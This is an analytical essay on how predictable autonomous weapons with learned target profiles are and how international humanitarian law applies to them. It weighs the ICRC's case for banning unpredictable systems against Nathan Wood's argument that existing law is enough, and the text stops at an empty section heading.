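# Unpredictable autonomous weapons: testing, accountability and the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants

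## What makes an autonomous weapon's behaviour hard to predict

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects and strikes targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, including landmines and ship-mounted guns that shoot down incoming missiles. States have discussed in Geneva for more than ten years whether these weapons need their own rules, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members negotiate by consensus.

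Much of the dispute concerns predictability, or how well people can anticipate what a system will do in given conditions. Whoever activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, and this is harder to predict when the weapon's software was trained on data instead of built from rules written by engineers. Some states and humanitarian organisations want a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons. Others think international humanitarian law (IHL), the existing law on conduct in armed conflict, already deals with them. Still others think the law should set an acceptable risk of error and hold every weapon to it. All of them use the word "unpredictable", which covers several faults with different causes and remedies.

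### Target profiles, written and learned

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) first published in October 2025, describes weapons that a person switches on and that then apply force when sensor measurements match a target profile. The sensors may measure heat, light, movement, shape, weight, sound or radio signals. A target profile is a general description, such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The weapon need not use artificial intelligence. The ICRC's definition excludes weapons that are autonomous only in navigation and those whose software only advises a human who then decides.

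The United States Department of Defense uses nearly the same definition, which Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call the standard view. In 2026 the CCW's group of governmental experts agreed on similar wording for *lethal* autonomous weapons, but added the condition that the system can engage a target in a way that results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood think this condition excludes few weapons, since a missile interceptor would meet it if debris from the intercepted missile can kill people on the ground. Narrower definitions have caused more trouble. Britain's defence ministry once reserved the term for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to say that it had no autonomous weapons.

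An autonomous weapon "selects" a target only in the sense that a sensor reading meets a condition, and the weapon then fires. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that machines do not decide or choose in any sense that matters to ethics or law.

A landmine has a very simple target profile. It explodes when a weight above a set value presses on the fuse, so its user can work out without a trial that a loaded tractor will set it off, just as an armoured car would. A close-in defence gun on a warship has a longer profile, with limits on the speed, direction and radar signature of an approaching object, but engineers wrote those limits and can check them. An operator usually watches the gun and can stop it firing.

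A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area and dives onto a target when it finds one. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the late 1980s, homes in on radar emissions. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) classes it among the older weapons that behave predictably because their tracking functions are simple. The paper contrasts it with newer systems such as Russia's Lancet, widely used in Ukraine, which reportedly includes AI-based targeting.

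Suppose a newer munition carries an image classifier, a neural network that turns the numbers in a camera frame, *x*, into a score *s*(*x*) for "tank". The munition dives when the score passes a threshold *t*. The network computes the score by multiplying and adding the numbers in successive layers, using millions of internal values called parameters. Rather than setting each parameter by hand, engineers supply labelled pictures, and a training algorithm adjusts the parameters until the network's scores agree with the labels. The weapon's target profile is the set of all images for which *s*(*x*) exceeds *t*. Testers can only sample this set because it is too large to list. Even a small grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades to a pixel, can take 256 to the power of 10,000 forms, a number more than 24,000 digits long.

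### Two senses of "predictable"

*Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) defines the predictability of an AI system as the degree to which one can say what it will do. The definition covers both correct and incorrect outcomes, so a fault that recurs every time it rains is predictable. A strike that nobody could have foreseen is unpredictable even if it hits a lawful target.

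In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2020) distinguishes technical from operational predictability. Technical predictability concerns whether a system will perform its task as well in use as it did in testing or earlier use. Operational predictability concerns whether people can say beforehand what particular actions the system will take on a given mission. A system can easily have the first without the second. A navy may know from long trials what share of incoming missiles its defence gun will stop, but still be unable to predict when the gun will next fire or at what.

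Some operational unpredictability comes with every autonomous weapon, the landmine included. It follows from the definition: if the user knew the target, time and place of the strike, there would be nothing left for the target profile to settle. So a demand that users foresee each strike exactly would exclude the whole class, and a demand for technical predictability would exclude only some of it. (What the law in fact requires on this point is in dispute.)

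In *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a summary of the institute's research, Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) say that predictability is neither static nor universally measurable, because it depends on the environment and on what the people involved are able to understand. A lieutenant with two days' training may be unable to anticipate well how a munition will behave in a city, even if the engineer who built it could do so on a test range.

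### Random and unpredictable are different things

A non-deterministic system can give different outputs for the same input, but this alone does not make a weapon hard to predict. Artillery shells fired with the same settings land in different places, yet their spread can be estimated in advance. A weapon can also be unpredictable even if its software always gives the same output for the same input.

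Two shells fired from the same gun at the same setting land in different places because powder, wind and barrel wear vary a little each time. Gunners cannot predict where the next shell will fall, but they know from thousands of firings how widely shells scatter. Engineers often express this scatter as the circular error probable, the radius within which half the rounds land. If the scatter is equal in all directions and follows a normal distribution, about 94% of rounds land within twice that radius and about 99.8% within three times. Although each shell's landing point is random, the risk is well known, and a commander can draw those circles on a map to see whether a school lies inside them.

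By contrast, a frozen image classifier, one whose parameters no longer change after approval, returns the same score every time it is given the same frame on suitable hardware, but its makers may have no idea how it will score a frame unlike any they tried. Its errors do not spread out from the correct answer in an orderly way, so there is no equivalent of the circle on the map. The network may recognise a tank from every angle yet also give a bus in evening light a high score as a tank.

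A neural network with frozen weights is usually deterministic software, but its behaviour is hard to predict because it has so many possible inputs and there is no theory of how the output changes from one to the next. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) correctly observes that small changes to a network's input may produce chaotic changes in its output and that nobody can test all conditions exhaustively. However, it confuses determinism with predictability when it contrasts neural networks with "deterministic software".

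### Randomness in the software

Randomness is still a source of unpredictability, and the best-studied case is the large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Few people propose using one to trigger a weapon. But Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Defense Llama, a language model that Scale AI has demonstrated for command and targeting tasks, and *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) applies the predictability problem to language models that advise commanders. Such tools fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon as long as a human makes the decision.

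A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network computes a score *z*ᵢ for each possible next token *i*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*), where *T* is a setting called temperature. At ordinary temperatures, the software then draws a token at random according to those probabilities. As *T* falls towards zero, nearly all the probability goes to the token with the highest score, and at zero the software takes that token. The output should then be deterministic in theory, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, but in practice it often varies.

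The usual explanation begins with rounding. Computers keep only so many digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors do many sums at once, so it seemed natural to think that the answer depended on which sums finished first.

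In September 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, published a post arguing that a language model can give different outputs for the same prompt mostly because of how servers batch requests. Their main objection to the explanation that parallel parts of the computation finish in varying order, quoted in Willison (2025), is that the typical computation contains no step in which that order affects the sum. To save time, a server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the low-level routines that do the arithmetic may add the same numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. Each routine is deterministic for a given batch, but the user can't choose which batch a request joins. If two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, a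 difference in the last digit can change which one is selected, and every later token then builds on a different text.

The company tested this by sending one prompt to a model 1,000 times. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a software vendor's account of the post, reports 80 different outputs from the 1,000 runs. All 1,000 outputs matched when the model used routines rewritten to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the first version of these routines reduced throughput by about 61.5%, and that the reduction fell to about 34% after engineers on SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, integrated them.

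*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent requests one at a time, so that no others could affect the arithmetic, and still found divergence at temperature zero. Servers store their work on the opening of a prompt and reuse it when the same opening comes back. This changes how many tokens the next pass computes together, which again changes the order of the sums. The same study notes that SGLang's speed figures come from runs with this store switched off, so the reported slowdown from determinism does not account for it. *LLM-42* (2026) judges the fixed-order routines a poor fit for busy commercial servers and suggests that their overhead may be why deterministic operation remains largely confined to debugging and verification.

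*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how numerical noise affects token probabilities across several processors and models. The effect was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between about 0.2 and 0.8, so the noise changes the answer where the model was close to undecided. An image classifier ought to show the same pattern, and the frames whose classification could change would be those that score near the threshold.

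This is the easiest of the five sources to address in weapons. The mechanism that He and colleagues identified hardly arises in a munition that runs its own classifier on its own computer, one fixed-size frame at a time, because the munition shares no server. A weapon or planning tool that sends its queries to a shared server is subject to it. In either case, designers can make the output repeatable if they accept slower computation. Investigators can then replay a failure exactly, although repeatable output can still be wrong.

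### Opacity

Opacity is the inability of users or reviewers to tell why a system gave a particular output. It makes behaviour in new cases harder to predict, though it does not change the behaviour itself, because people ordinarily predict what a system will do from the reasons for what it did before. Someone who knows that a mine responds to weight, for example, can work out whether a tractor would set it off. A network's 97% score on a test set does not support that kind of reasoning, because it does not show which features the network relies on. The network may have learned the outline of a tank's turret, or the churned mud that surrounded tanks in the training pictures. Either could produce the same score, and the difference might not show until the network had to identify a tank on tarmac.

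*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* stresses that opacity and autonomy are separate properties. The danger comes from combining them. When an opaque program marks possible threats on a screen, a person can look and disagree. If the same program is in a weapon that engages whatever it marks, its mistakes become strikes that users did not foresee and perhaps could not have foreseen. The person at the screen is still an imperfect safeguard. Spazian and colleagues mention automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily, and an operator who cannot see the reasons for an output has little basis for questioning it.

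### Distribution shift

A learned system's test results hold for conditions like those of the test. Distribution shift is the difference between the conditions in which engineers trained or tested a system and those it meets in use. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model trained in forest that misidentifies vehicles in desert. They also describe a weapon trained on many landscapes but validated only in temperate Europe. If engineers keep adjusting the system until it does well in the European trials, it may fit those trials too closely and do worse in the tropics, even though its training data covered them. Both examples are hypothetical, but the underlying weakness, which engineers call brittleness, is well documented in civilian AI. The decline in performance can be steep, and changes that a human observer would think irrelevant can cause it.

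A shift in the mix of traffic can do harm even when the classifier performs on each type of object exactly as it did in testing. Suppose that it recognises 95% of tanks and mistakes 1% of civilian lorries for tanks. In a test on 1,000 of each, it flags 950 tanks and 10 lorries, so about 1% of its flags are wrong. Over a road with 10 tanks and 1,000 lorries, it flags nine or ten tanks and again 10 lorries, so about half of its strikes would hit civilians. Only the mix of traffic has changed, and the user may not know that mix in advance.

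Weather, damage, camouflage, a new vehicle type or a worn camera lens can all make a weapon's inputs differ from its training data, and nobody can list every such cause. UNIDIR (2021), summarising its study of data problems in military systems, concludes that such systems will suffer failures "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate", which it calls known unknowns. However, users can often identify a general risk, such as a model trained without images of snow, even if they cannot say which image it will get wrong. A commander can act on that general knowledge by keeping the weapon out of the snow.

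### In-service learning

Up to this point the parameters have stayed fixed, but in-service learning changes them after the system enters use, in response to what it encounters. The weapon in the field then no longer has the parameters that reviewers examined when they approved it. Two munitions from the same production batch may come to differ because they flew over different ground. Training also needs correct labels, and in combat there is seldom anyone to supply them. The system would have to treat its own earlier outputs, or some rough proxy for success, as correct, which could reinforce an early mistake.

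The ICRC singles out weapons that machine learning can change after activation, because their users may be unable to understand, predict or explain the output. Lundgren and Wood come close to agreeing, writing that such a system almost certainly could not undergo the testing and validation needed to field it permissibly. But they object to including real-time learning in the definition of autonomy, because doing so makes the case against all autonomous weapons by describing the hardest one. They are right, since the standard definition does not require a weapon to learn while in use, and a manufacturer can sell a weapon trained by machine learning with its parameters frozen.

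Learning in the field differs from retraining at a depot. An armed force may retrain a model there and issue the new version to its units, but each version is a frozen model that reviewers can examine if they have time. Learning in the field also differs from "drift", a term writers on military AI often use for a decline in performance after deployment. Drift can happen to a frozen model, for example when the enemy repaints its vehicles. This is a distribution shift, which freezing the parameters does not prevent.

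### Other systems, and an enemy

An autonomous weapon combines sensors, software, radio links and moving parts, and it operates among other such systems. Spazian and colleagues warn that hidden interactions within and between systems can create unintended feedback loops. They think these interactions are more likely where machine learning is involved. Simple written rules can also produce them. For example, two patrol vehicles on opposite sides of a border might each have a rule to return fire. If one mistakes a warning shot for an attack and fires, the other fires back, and both have followed their rules. Predicting this exchange would require knowing both rules, but neither army discloses its rule to the other. Swarms, in which many drones respond to one another, multiply the possible interactions. Spazian and colleagues add that backup components, the usual engineering remedy, can themselves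 make a system more complex and harder to oversee.

An enemy who tries to deceive the weapon makes its behaviour harder to predict than chance factors such as weather do, because the enemy can search for the classifier's weak points. An opponent can set up a cheap radio emitter to attract a munition that homes in on radar, look for paint patterns that lower a network's score for "tank", or park a vehicle that raises that score beside a clinic. Such deception undermines error statistics as well as predictions about a single attack. Estimates of artillery scatter stay valid because wind and powder behave next month as they did last month, but an error rate from trials without an opponent stops being reliable once the enemy captures an intact munition and takes it apart.

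### The legal rules in brief

IHL does not mention autonomous weapons by name, but its rules apply to them as to any other weapon. The duty to distinguish requires those who fight to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. It follows that IHL forbids any use of an indiscriminate *weapon*, which is one that by its nature cannot be directed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as IHL requires. IHL also forbids an indiscriminate *attack*, which is a particular use of any weapon, however accurate, that the attacker does not or cannot direct at a specific military objective.

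The rule of proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the attacker should expect it to cause incidental harm to civilians that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify targets, to choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm, and to cancel or suspend an attack if the target turns out to be unlawful or the expected harm excessive. Both rules depend on what people expect and can check at the time, so they are difficult to apply to a weapon that strikes hours after its activation. The ICRC interprets the law as requiring commanders to assess in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, over the whole area and period of its operation.

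The last rule, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, applies before any fighting. It requires each state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. In this weapons review, reviewers of a learned system have to judge its target profile by testing it on a sample of inputs, because they cannot read the profile directly.

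## The case for prohibiting unpredictable autonomous weapons

The ICRC, which has called for binding rules on autonomous weapons since 2021, makes the fullest legal case for a ban. In its position paper, it argues that IHL already forbids using a weapon whose behaviour the user cannot predict, and that states should write this prohibition into a treaty. It repeated the demand in November 2026, after the CCW's members agreed to develop an instrument within two years but not to negotiate a binding treaty, as Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

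### The blind-firing argument

The ICRC starts from the ban on indiscriminate weapons. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A weapon is lawful only if its users can direct it at a specific military objective and limit its effects as IHL requires.
2. Users can do this only if they can understand, predict and explain what the weapon will do.
3. Some autonomous weapons work in a way that prevents any user from doing so.
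4. Nobody can therefore direct these weapons or limit their effects, and using one is "tantamount to blind firing".
5. So these weapons are indiscriminate by nature, and IHL prohibits them.

The opening premise restates customary law. The argument depends mainly on the claim that a user who cannot predict or explain a weapon's behaviour cannot direct it. A soldier who holds a rifle over a wall and fires without looking may hit an enemy, but he did not direct the bullet at that enemy and could as easily have hit a child. On the ICRC's reasoning, someone who activates a weapon without knowing what will set it off is in the same position, even if the weapon happens to hit a tank.

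The ICRC compares autonomous weapons to guided bombs. A commander who orders a strike with a laser-guided bomb needs to know that smoke can block the laser in order to judge whether the bomb will hit its target. The user of an autonomous weapon likewise needs to know what its sensors measure, what its target profile covers, and how darkness, weather or enemy deception could affect either.

Whether any weapons prevent this is a factual question. According to the ICRC, the target profile must describe only military objectives, the sensor must detect the relevant features, the software or fuse must process them reliably, and the munition must hit the target the software selected. In a system that uses machine learning, the target profile is the difficulty because nobody can read it. The ICRC adds that opacity may prevent the legal reviewer, the commander or both from doing their jobs.

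It also requires a weapon to be capable of lawful use in *all* of its normal or expected circumstances, so a munition that is predictable over desert but not over towns would fail if its owner expected to use it over towns.

Even a weapon that is not indiscriminate by nature can be used indiscriminately. The ICRC gives the example of a system that strikes a type of troop carrier, in an area where the user should expect civilian vehicles to trigger it too. Activating the system there would be an indiscriminate attack, and so would activating it without knowing what else might trigger it.

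### Weapons that change, and swarms

The ICRC is especially worried about systems that can change how they function through machine learning after an attack has begun. With most munitions, a commander relies on what reviewers found when they tested the weapon, but those findings may no longer apply if the weapon keeps learning in use. The ICRC also holds that a state must review a weapon again if a modification affects how it selects or engages targets. A munition that modified itself in this way in flight would need a new review before it struck, which nobody could carry out. This is the strongest part of the ICRC's case because it applies however accurate the weapon was when it was approved.

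Swarms raise a different problem because they may show emergent behaviour, patterns that arise from how members respond to one another and that no single member's rules describe. If each of 20 drones can be in any of ten states, the swarm has 10²⁰ possible states, far too many to test. Engineers can only run many trials and report how often each outcome occurred. The ICRC observes that predictions about such systems must rest on probability distributions, which depend on the inputs people anticipate. It doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects on that basis. It concludes that "such machine learning-based" weapons would probably be indiscriminate by nature, but its premise was about swarms, which need not use machine learning.

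The ICRC's view of a single munition with a frozen model is less clear. It includes weapons that incorporate machine learning among those likely to have unpredictable effects, and does not limit this to weapons that keep learning in service. In a 2023 joint appeal, quoted in Northeast Herald's *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*, the UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president called machine learning algorithms "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself". That description hardly fits a frozen model, which stopped changing before deployment. In 2024 the ICRC's president objected instead to "opaque" machine learning algorithms, which does cover frozen models.

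The scope of the ban depends heavily on which systems count as unpredictable. If it covers only systems that keep learning after activation, manufacturers can comply by freezing the parameters. If it covers opaque learned systems generally, it would prohibit a munition that relies on an image classifier, even if that munition performed well in trials.

### The proposed bans and limits

The ICRC's 2024 *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* contains draft treaty wording that would prohibit states from developing, producing, stockpiling, transferring or using any autonomous weapon that fails either of two conditions. A human user must be able to understand, predict and explain how the weapon will function in any normal or expected circumstances, and in particular what will trigger it. The user must also be able to predict and limit its effects as IHL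 requires. A system whose triggers nobody could explain would therefore be prohibited even if it had a good safety record.

A separate ban would cover weapons triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people, however predictable those weapons are. The main legal reason is that a person's status can change within seconds, and often only context reveals the change. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like one about to raise it. The ICRC notes that even states disagree about the white flag, which Belgium and France treat as surrender and the United States and Canada treat as a wish to negotiate. A civilian stealing weapons from a base is a lawful target if he means to help the enemy but not if he is stealing for his own gain, and no sensor measures motive. The ICRC adds that swarms unable to recognise the wounded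 or surrendering could leave no survivors, which might breach the rule against denying quarter.

Other autonomous weapons would remain lawful but could strike only military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. A hotel that houses troops for a week is a military objective only by use, and stops being one when the troops leave. Even a weapon that recognises such an object perfectly can kill civilians if the object has returned to civilian use. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a bus that had carried soldiers but was back in civilian service by the time of the strike.

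States would also have to limit the weapon's operating time, area of operation and number of targets. Under the position paper, it could be used only where civilians and civilian objects are absent. The 2024 wording is less strict and refers to avoiding concentrations of them. Where feasible, a human should supervise the weapon and be able to switch it off; otherwise, it must destroy or neutralise itself.

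These limits restrict where the weapon goes and what it encounters, so its user has less to predict. They are also close to what armed forces already do, since the ICRC reports that most current systems attack objects such as missiles, away from civilians and under supervision.

### Landmines as a precedent

The ICRC regards landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. In 1907 states agreed that certain naval contact mines must become harmless once their users lost control of them. A 1980 CCW protocol on landmines proved too weak, so in 1996 states added requirements for fencing and monitoring and limited how long mines could stay active. Most states still thought this insufficient for mines that people set off, and in 1997 they banned anti-personnel mines. The ICRC infers from this history that rules on careful use may not be enough for a weapon that its victim triggers.

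The comparison with landmines supports some of the ICRC's proposals better than others. A landmine's mechanism is about as predictable as a weapon's can be, because enough weight on the fuse sets it off. Landmines kill civilians because the fuse responds to a farmer's weight as it does to a soldier's, and may keep working long after the soldiers have left. This is a good reason to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to limit how long the others operate, but a much weaker reason to ban software whose response to a new input nobody can foresee. The 1997 treaty also distinguished mines by whether they target people or vehicles, rather than by how predictable they are. It left anti-vehicle mines lawful, although nobody knows in advance which vehicle will trigger one.

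States also banned anti-personnel mines after seeing what they did, whereas there is far less evidence so far on weapons with learned target profiles. The ICRC replies that the most successful bans came before a weapon reached the battlefield, and cites the 1868 ban on certain exploding bullets and the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. Once armies have a weapon, they are reluctant to give it up before their adversaries do, as has happened with mines. This is a fair argument for acting early, but people knew what an exploding bullet or a blinding laser would do to a person. The objection to unpredictable weapons is that people do not know what they will do, so states would be banning them because of uncertainty rather than a known injury.

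### What the campaign groups add

Human Rights Watch co-founded Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of 270 organisations. Both want two bans and a set of limits, much as the ICRC does, but they define one of the bans by a lack of human control rather than by unpredictability. Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies* calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that do not allow "meaningful human control", such as those whose area or duration of operation nobody can limit, or whose type of target could change during an operation without human approval. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with a Harvard Law School clinic, treats predictability as one component of control, alongside reliability, the operator's ability to intervene, and limits on time and place.

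The two approaches can lead to different results. Suppose a munition has a written rule to search for radars for an hour and then attack artillery. Any user can predict the switch, so it would not make the weapon unpredictable in the ICRC's sense. On a plain reading, however, the campaign's policy would ban the munition unless a human approved the change of target during the operation. A manufacturer might answer that the human approved it by activating a weapon with that rule. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) warns that negotiators' growing focus on legal compliance risks playing down human control.

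The groups also rely more heavily on dignity to justify a ban on targeting people. Stop Killer Robots' *Ethical Considerations Statement to UNGA informal consultations on LAWS 12 May* (2025) argues that no machine can recognise a human as a human being or understand what it means to end a life. A bullet cannot do so either, but the person who fires it can. The objection is that nobody considers the particular person whom an autonomous weapon kills. The ICRC makes an ethical argument of this kind too, but its legal argument depends on what sensors can recognise and would weaken if machines became good at recognising surrender. The dignity argument would not weaken, because it applies even to a perfectly accurate weapon, but for the same reason it cannot show what is wrong with unpredictability.

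The Stop Killer Robots campaign expects weapons that target people to reproduce sexism, racism and ableism from their training data. Errors could then fall mainly on certain groups even if the average error rate looked acceptable.

Human Rights Watch would apply the proposed treaty to policing as well as war, which goes further than the ICRC's position paper. Police may use lethal force only as a last resort to protect life, and an autonomous weapon could not de-escalate a confrontation by talking to someone. A frightened person might not know how to behave in front of a machine, and the machine might classify signs of fear as a threat. The ICRC left human rights law out of its position paper, but in 2026 it too warned that anti-personnel autonomous weapons could spread to police use.

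### From probabilities to "indiscriminate by nature"

The ICRC's argument is weakest where it infers that a swarm is indiscriminate by nature because people can predict its behaviour only in terms of probabilities. People can predict any weapon's behaviour only in those terms. Shells scatter and bombs sometimes fail to follow their guidance, yet IHL does not ban artillery as such. If probabilistic knowledge were enough to make a weapon indiscriminate, hardly any weapon would be lawful. The ICRC is also inconsistent on this point. It writes in one passage of its position paper that opacity makes a weapon indiscriminate by nature, in the summary that it "potentially" does so, and in the passage on swarms that the weapons would "likely" be indiscriminate.

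A better version of the argument relies on the ICRC's remark that the probabilities depend on *anticipated* inputs. Suppose a share *q* of the objects a weapon meets in use resemble those in its tests, and it misclassifies a share *e* of these. Nobody knows the error rate for the rest, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The overall error rate therefore lies between *qe* and *qe* + (1 − *q*). If *q* is 95% and *e* is 1%, the range is about 1% to about 6%. If *q* falls to 80%, the range is under 1% to about 21%, even though the test result is the same. A commander will seldom know *q*. This matters less for artillery, because the scatter of shells does not depend on whether tanks or buses are in the field.

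The same point helps justify the demand for explanation, which otherwise looks excessive. Gunners can aim well with tables compiled from past firings even if they cannot explain the aerodynamics. They need an explanation only when conditions differ from those in the tables, and a weapon that uses machine learning is likely to meet conditions unlike those in its tests often.

The ICRC's complaint should be that users of some weapons have no reliable probabilities for what those weapons will do. This is a sound reason to treat activating such a weapon among civilians as blind firing, but it does not apply to every swarm or every learned system. A swarm that has flown thousands of trials over open sea, and is used only there against warships, may have a well-established error rate, though it may have none for use over a port. The fault would then be using it over the port, which the rule against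 indiscriminate *attacks* already covers. "Indiscriminate by nature" best fits a weapon whose targeting can change without limit after activation, because no earlier test would describe its behaviour in any setting.

The ICRC reasonably replies that a ban need not depend on the phrase. States have often prohibited weapons with some lawful uses because they judged that the risks outweighed the military benefit, and they could do the same with weapons controlled by opaque machine-learning systems. But this is a different argument, which requires an estimate of the benefit and a comparison with the weapons an army would otherwise use, which might be unguided shells. The blind-firing argument would have required neither if it had worked as first stated.

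### How predictable is sufficiently predictable?

The ICRC would ban weapons whose effects users cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. Elsewhere it asks for "a reasonable degree of certainty". It gives no error rate and does not say how much testing would be enough. Two states could ratify the same ban and disagree about a munition that hits the wrong vehicle once in 200 strikes, and each could claim to be complying. This is awkward, because the ICRC accepts that a rigorous weapons review should already impose many of its limits, and wants a treaty partly because states disagree about what existing law requires. (Negotiators have not settled the matter either: Human Rights Watch reports that the CCW experts' final text of September 2026 dropped its references to predictability.)

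Defenders of the ban can reply that IHL relies throughout on standards without numerical thresholds. Commanders must judge whether civilian harm would be "excessive" and which precautions are "feasible", and the rules give no number for either. The ICRC's standard also gets some content from its purpose, which is that users can predict enough to decide whether they can direct the weapon at a military objective and limit its effects. This requires more predictability near a town than in mid-ocean, so a single figure would not suit both. Manufacturers would also be tempted to design for the test if there were a set figure, and a good test result may reveal little about errors in use.

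Supporters of a prohibition can add that much of the ICRC's package does not depend on the vague standard of unpredictability. An inspector can check whether a weapon's target profile represents people, or whether it shuts down after an hour, without estimating an error rate. States could also ban in-service learning in plain terms. The hard case would then be a weapon that targets tanks using a classifier that no longer learns but is still opaque. If its users obeyed the rule restricting it to places without civilians, its mistakes would seldom kill civilians, and the exact threshold for unpredictability would matter much less. The threshold would matter most if states adopted the ban on unpredictable weapons without the other limits.

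## The case that existing law is enough

The ICRC wants states to decide in advance which autonomous weapons are too unpredictable to own. Others reply that IHL already deals with unpredictability by requiring commanders to judge each attack on its own facts. The fullest recent statement of this view is *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* by Nathan Wood (2026), who studies the ethics of military technology at the Hamburg University of Technology. Wood accepts that the duty to distinguish limits where and how armed forces may use autonomous weapons, but argues that it "cannot underpin any blanket prohibitions" on the weapons that exist now or soon will.

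### Attacks rather than weapons

Wood starts from the text of Additional Protocol I, which allows an attack that the attacker expects to kill civilians if the target is military, the attacker has minimised the harm, and the remaining harm is proportionate. Wood infers that the mere possibility of a weapon hitting a civilian cannot make that weapon unlawful.

These duties fall on the people who use weapons. A grenade cannot tell a soldier from a child, and IHL does not require it to, because the person who throws it must make that distinction. Wood argues that critics wrongly assign this duty to the weapon when they object that the weapon cannot perform it. He treats a weapon's poor ability to discriminate much like a bomb's blast radius, as a fact that determines where a commander may use it.

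The protocol contains one test of the weapon itself, the ban on indiscriminate weapons. Wood thinks existing autonomous weapons pass this test because their users can direct them by choosing the place, time and target profile.

Some anti-tank weapons search for vehicles by their sound or the vibrations they make in the ground, and may mistake a bulldozer or a tractor for a tank. Using one in empty country would raise no difficulty. Using one near a building site might be unlawful, but Wood says this depends on the facts. Destroying the enemy's tanks may be critical, there may be no more discriminating weapon available, and the risk to the bulldozer drivers may be proportionate. On this view, using the same munition in the same place could become unlawful once a construction crew arrived.

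Wood extends the argument to weapons that target people, which the ICRC would ban. When regular armies fight each other, the software has to recognise an enemy uniform about as well as a soldier would. The law protects those who *clearly* express an intention to surrender, so the software needs only to recognise raised hands or a white flag. In a civil war, fighters may dress like civilians, but then a human soldier cannot tell them apart either and must often hold fire until someone joins the fighting. A cautious weapon could likewise treat everyone as a civilian until it detected a person aiming a gun at friendly troops. It would miss lookouts and people laying bombs, but those mistakes would spare lives.

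### The bomb and the drone

Wood's main example is an enemy command centre in a city, with an office building next door. Five to ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries, work in the command centre among the soldiers. Suppose proportionality would permit up to 20 civilian deaths. The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which would kill everyone in the command centre, or send in a small armed drone that recognises combat dress well and weapons less well. The drone would kill all the soldiers and probably three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol.

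Wood argues that the drone raises no legal problem that the bomb does not. The drone picks out the cleaner and shoots her, whereas the bomb kills her because she is near a target, but in both cases the attacker intends to hit the command centre. The drone is not an agent, so it cannot break the law itself. If the breach is using a weapon that cannot tell cleaners from soldiers, the bomb is worse, because it cannot tell anyone apart. Attackers must also choose the means that minimise civilian harm, so Wood concludes that the law would *require* the drone here, unless the attacker had an overriding need to keep it for another mission.

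(He acknowledges that some scholars and the International Criminal Court would consider the bomb unlawful too, because it can destroy the centre only by killing the civilians inside. He rejects this view because it would reward armies for placing their headquarters among civilians.)

The conclusion in this example does not depend on the error rate Wood assumes for the drone, which critics say nobody would know. If the drone cannot leave the building, it can kill at most the ten civilians whom the bomb would have killed anyway, however badly its classifier performs. The comparison fails if the drone can fly out into the street, or if the attacker could have sent soldiers instead of dropping a bomb. So the example supports strict limits on where the drone can operate at least as much as it supports trust in the software, and the ICRC wants such limits too.

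The argument also depends on how broadly an attacker may define the target. A cleaner's death inside a command centre is plausibly incidental to an attack on the centre. But if a commander could name a whole town as the target, the death of every civilian there whom a drone mistook for a soldier would also be incidental. Additional Protocol I rules this out by forbidding bombardment that treats clearly separate military objectives in a town as one. The law is less clear about a swarm searching 50 square kilometres of farmland for vehicles.

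The mop example is a bigger problem for Wood's proposal that, in civil wars, the weapon should fire only when it detects someone aiming a gun. Its safety would then depend on telling guns from other objects, which the drone in his own example does badly. His evidence that machines can recognise surrender is also weak, since it rests on claims reported in 2015 about South Korean sentry guns.

### Soldiers and older weapons also err

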